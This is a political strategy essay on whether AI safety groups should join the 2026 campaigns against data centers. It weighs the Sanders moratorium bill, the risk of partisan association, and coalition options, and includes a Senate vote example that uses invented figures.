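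Masley suspects that if one candidate wanted strict rules for AI models and another wanted to ban data centers, voters would see the ban as tougher. A politician who had passed a moratorium could claim to have dealt with AI, and anyone who then proposed safety rules for models would be asking for a second AI law. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* raises a similar worry, that a moratorium could leave people who fear AI worse off.

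The 2026 campaigns partly support Masley's view, because candidates in both parties competed to sound tough on data centers. But between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to data centers rose sharply without reducing support for AI regulation. Sanders and Hawley both want controls on AI models as well as a national moratorium. A moratorium is more likely to crowd out other AI laws among politicians who took up the data center issue only because the polls changed.

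Masley also worries that environmental arguments teach people that AI is useless. Someone who believes that each chatbot question is a terrible waste of energy may doubt that the chatbot is powerful, let alone dangerous. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation, so people don't necessarily conclude that AI is too useless to regulate.

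Masley makes one large exception, for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill fits that description fairly well. He also wants AI safety groups to talk to data center opponents, as long as the groups don't repeat claims about water that they believe are false. He argues that people who already make extreme claims about the future need to be especially careful about facts that anyone can check.

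### Could AI safety groups steer the campaign?

Some people in AI safety don't think a moratorium is good policy but would accept parts of one in return for a say in what else it contains. One suggestion is to ask a county commissioner who is drafting a data center ban to add a clause that keeps untested AI models out of the county. The county probably couldn't enforce the clause, but it is meant to get people asking what an untested model is. A clause in a state ballot measure would reach far more people, even if the measure failed.

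The clause would be easy to add, and voters approved nearly all of the local data center measures in November. But California, which uses ballot measures heavily, limits each initiative to a single subject. Voters may also feel tricked if they learn that an AI safety group slipped its own demand into a measure about water. The Dossier already calls the moratorium campaign a "Trojan horse", and a hidden clause would make that accusation partly true.

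A local ban also helps AI safety groups less than it helps their partners. Neighbors who want quiet get it once the developer leaves, but this doesn't reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the developer builds somewhere else, perhaps under a government with weaker rules. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved just across the state line. It concludes that the country needs a national moratorium to give states and towns time to write rules.

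The broader argument for joining is that AI safety groups are too small to win alone. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build advanced AI drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy, then head of left coalition at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that whoever organized would shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants advocates to take "side roads" through people's worries about their children and nearby data centers.

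Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that such alliances lead to different policies from the ones AI safety groups want. He expects larger groups in the coalition to keep the demands they care about and drop the rest. They might accept a halt to data center construction without the export ban, or limits on releasing AI without limits on how companies use it internally. He told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast and newsletter, that a person worried about jobs may not mind if companies keep their best models to themselves. For someone worried about losing control of AI, those unreleased models could be the most dangerous ones.

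*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that an anti-AI movement is happening whether Leicht likes it or not, so AI safety advocates should get involved and steer it. It argues that if they have too little influence to do that, they probably have too little to do much damage either. Leicht answered in the comments that he was worried about damage to AI safety, not to the movement. A small group can easily ruin its own reputation without any power over a large coalition.

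The Sanders bill is the best available evidence on steering, and it supports both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning about extinction from AI, met Sanders in February. The bill he introduced in March clearly includes AI safety ideas, though we can't tell how much the meeting contributed. Most of the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium concern other subjects. Leicht's prediction is about what would happen later, when sponsors had to give something up to pass the bill.

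Joining to bargain deliberately ties AI safety to opposition to data centers, so it is safe only if Republicans don't see that opposition as left-wing, or don't mind. That may be true in a county where conservative farmers lead the campaign. But Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) counts conservative farmers in Michigan, along with protesters elsewhere, as part of an alliance that "many of us on the Left have always dreamed of." A Republican official could quote that line to argue that the farmers were helping the Left.

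### Using the backlash to pass AI laws

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to use the opposition to data centers as a starting point. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they worry that companies can withstand losing many building disputes and would rather have those than a debate about how people use AI. Companies may still win when a project matters enough to them. After officials in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a data center, its developers sued the town of 3,000 and got a settlement that let construction go ahead.

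The two want states to regulate AI and governments to tax the computing it uses. They also support "public AI", meaning publicly controlled systems that serve the public rather than earn a profit. This approach partly answers Masley's worry about crowding out, because the data center campaign becomes a reason to pass the next law. It also avoids the Senate, at least at first, so losing Republican support would do less damage in states that Democrats control.

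However, the approach could leave out AI risk almost entirely. Schneier and Sanders think the greatest danger is the concentration of wealth and power, and they call the AI companies' arguments about safety "more marketing than principled concern". They would be useful allies in campaigning for a state law that holds AI companies accountable, but poor ones for a law to prevent the loss of control of AI. Their language about "trillionaire oligarchs" is also more common on the left, although some conservatives use it too.

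Some critics of moratoria would pursue AI oversight without opposing data centers. In Asterisk, Nat Purser recommends that Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund an AI safety institute with the power to require tests of advanced models. Another Jacobin article, which gives the opposite advice from the one about farmers, calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" that avoids the real work of democratic oversight. These proposals are easier to explain as AI safety, but pursuing them wouldn't give AI safety groups hundreds of local allies that are already organized.

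### Should Republicans come first?

The August 2026 proposal to stop appealing to the left and concentrate on Republican politicians is meant to keep Republicans from turning away by giving them their own reasons and messengers. A reader of Transformer's article similarly argued that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration, and suggested talking to Trump's supporters about a future in which people depend on government payments and can't improve their lives through hard work.

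Humans First shows that this can work, but also that a group can lose its nonpartisan identity. Its launch meeting included both Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the Sunrise Movement. A month later the group reintroduced itself as a conservative organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. It had started as a nonpartisan effort to build a grassroots movement on AI safety and had recruited Amy Kremer to reach conservatives, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Kremer became its chair in April.

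In June, the new version had rallies planned in at least 13 places in five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). By July, the protests had grown to 142 locations in 42 states, The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported. Kremer compared the anger at data centers to the beginnings of the Tea Party, a comparison more likely to appeal to conservatives than one with the climate movement.

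But the group's history exposed it to criticism. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, written for the conservative Daily Wire, accused it of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to set up its protests. Kremer really is conservative, but the group did grow out of AI safety. Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* had predicted this kind of trouble. He argues that 99 senators voted to protect state AI laws in 2025 partly because conservative opposition looked genuine, and that visible AI safety organizing on the right would have made that opposition easier to dismiss.

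The advice to stop appealing to the left also looks worse since the election. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a bill that neglects them may never get a vote. An AI law will probably still be short of Republican votes, which is a reason to spend more effort on Republicans, but not to abandon Democrats, who will supply most of the votes.

### Would staying out prevent the link?

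Keeping away from data center opponents can't stop politicians from linking AI safety to data centers, because Sanders has already done so in a bill. His critics also link the two. The Dossier blames donors and groups linked to effective altruism for rallies and news coverage about water and electricity bills. Masley, an effective altruist, knows of no AI safety group that promotes misleading statistics about water. So critics were blaming AI safety groups for arguments that those groups had mostly avoided.

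Critics of a moratorium can call it partisan whether or not AI safety groups are involved. After Governor Hochul's order in New York, a White House official told Axios that "Democrats want to stifle innovation" and weaken the country in its competition with China.

A group that joins and appears on a list of supporters can no longer say that its critics invented its connection to data center opponents. Most voters will never see the list, but Senate staff and reporters may look for it. If the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden is a good guide, staying out would mainly protect the groups that stay out and do little to change what the public thinks of the cause.

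This suggests that some groups could campaign against data centers while others stay neutral enough to advise both parties. Leicht doubts that outsiders would see the two kinds of group as separate, since the same donors often fund both. His doubt is reasonable, because opponents can look up a shared funder more easily than they can explain a difference in strategy. Separate funding and leadership would help, and the neutral groups would have to decline some potentially useful joint events.

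Staying out also has a drawback if the public will link AI safety to data center opposition anyway. People would then hear about AI risk mainly from Sanders, and about AI safety groups mainly from the groups' critics.

### How a one-point fall could sink a law

National support for an AI law can stay almost the same while the law loses the votes it needs to pass. The numbers in this example are invented.

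Suppose that 70 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans support a law requiring outside experts to test advanced AI models, and that the parties are the same size. An AI safety group then allies with an environmental organization, and Democratic support rises by 8 points while Republican support falls by 10. In a second scenario, the group works with ranchers and electricity customers instead, and Republican support rises by 10 points while Democratic support stays the same.

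| Alliance (invented numbers) | Democrats | Republicans | Both parties | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 |
| Environmental organization | 78% | 50% | 64% | 28 |
| Ranchers and ratepayers | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A pollster who reported only the total would conclude that the environmental alliance had cost the law one point:

(78 + 50) / 2 = 64, compared with (70 + 60) / 2 = 65

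A Republican senator would notice that the law no longer had a majority among the voters who decide Republican primaries.

Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate. If they all vote for the law, it needs four Republican votes to get past a filibuster. It then needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, which would take 11 Republican senators if every senator votes. Suppose that 12 of the 44 Republican senators would vote for the law when 60 percent of Republican voters support it, but only 3 would when 50 percent do. Without the alliance, the law would get 56 + 12 = 68 votes, enough for the Senate to override a veto. With the alliance, it would get 56 + 3 = 59, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

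In practice, not every Democrat would vote for the law, so extra Democratic support could help. Leicht notes that two moderate Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the Sanders bill within hours. But in this example, the alliance would have to win over nine hesitant Democrats just to replace the nine Republicans it lost.

The president's signature also depends more on Republican opinion than on overall opinion. Leicht argued in an exchange over *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* that anyone who could persuade 60 senators would probably persuade the president too, because both respond to similar political pressure. That is less convincing now that 56 of those senators could be Democrats, because Trump has little to fear from Democratic voters.

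None of this shows that an environmental alliance would lower support among Republicans by 10 points, because the published experiments on association haven't measured that effect. If the loss were 1 or 2 points, the gain among Democrats could easily outweigh it. In a state where Democrats hold the governorship and the legislature, even a 10-point loss might not stop a law from passing.

### Partners, messages and levels of government

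The table compares six ways to cooperate.

| What an AI safety group does | Partners | Message | Level of government | Main attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the Sanders bill | Progressive Democrats, environmental groups | Jobs, wealth, extinction | Federal | Export ban and federal approval of AI products | Strongest association with the left |
| Adds an AI clause to a local ban | County officials, petitioners | Untested models | Local | Cheap publicity | May look like a trick |
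| Supports rules on bills and water | Ranchers, ratepayers | Fairness to households | State | Goodwill among conservatives | No direct effect on AI risk |
| Supports a state AI law | Conservative or mixed groups | Protecting people from AI companies | State | Governs AI itself, without the Senate | Congress could override it |
| Asks the president to vet new models | Populist conservatives | Dangerous AI | Federal, by executive order | Needs no votes in Congress | A president can cancel it |
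| Opposes a federal ban on state AI laws | Anyone who objects | States' powers, child safety | Federal | Partners need to agree on very little | Only prevents a loss |

Opposing a federal ban on state AI laws has the best record, since it led to the Senate's 99–1 vote against one in 2025. Leicht argues that this worked because people with different motives can easily unite to stop something, whereas they have to agree on details to pass a law. AI safety groups could work with environmentalists on such a campaign at fairly low risk if conservatives were just as visible.

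Republicans will probably react more to the partners AI safety groups choose than to the subjects they campaign on. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends town halls, unions, churches and movements such as No Kings. A church can bring in people from both parties, but working with No Kings, which exists to protest against Trump, would send a very different signal. Leicht would rather have several narrow organizations than one mass movement, and he praises Encode, a youth group that campaigned for a law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If one such group became controversial, the others could carry on.

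Conservative partners will sometimes support demands about AI models too. In May, Kremer and Bannon signed an open letter thanking Trump for considering an order to vet potentially dangerous models before release, according to The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING*. Humans First also backed Governor DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights in Florida, which passed the state senate but stalled, Spitfire News reported. Neither measure depended on a halt to construction, so an AI safety group could support requests like these without taking a position on data centers, and so avoid the association.

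Local and state campaigns carry less partisan risk than national ones, but they have less effect on AI. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that moratoria have succeeded mostly at the local level. Leicht told ChinaTalk that companies could probably buy off much of the local resistance by paying for things residents want. He thinks state politicians have a stronger story because they can connect a data center in their state with national arguments about money and power.

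Which states pass moratoria could also affect the politics. Purser warns that if only Democratic states adopt them, data centers will move to more conservative places with looser rules. That could make the split between states look partisan, but it could also put data centers near more Republican voters, who might then object to them.

Ranchers and ratepayers are the most promising partners in the worked example, but they may lose interest in AI once they win a good rule on wells or electricity bills. An AI safety group that helped them win it would have earned some trust, but no promise of help in return. The group would need to raise the subject of AI models during the campaign, openly enough that nobody could later accuse it of using the ranchers as cover.
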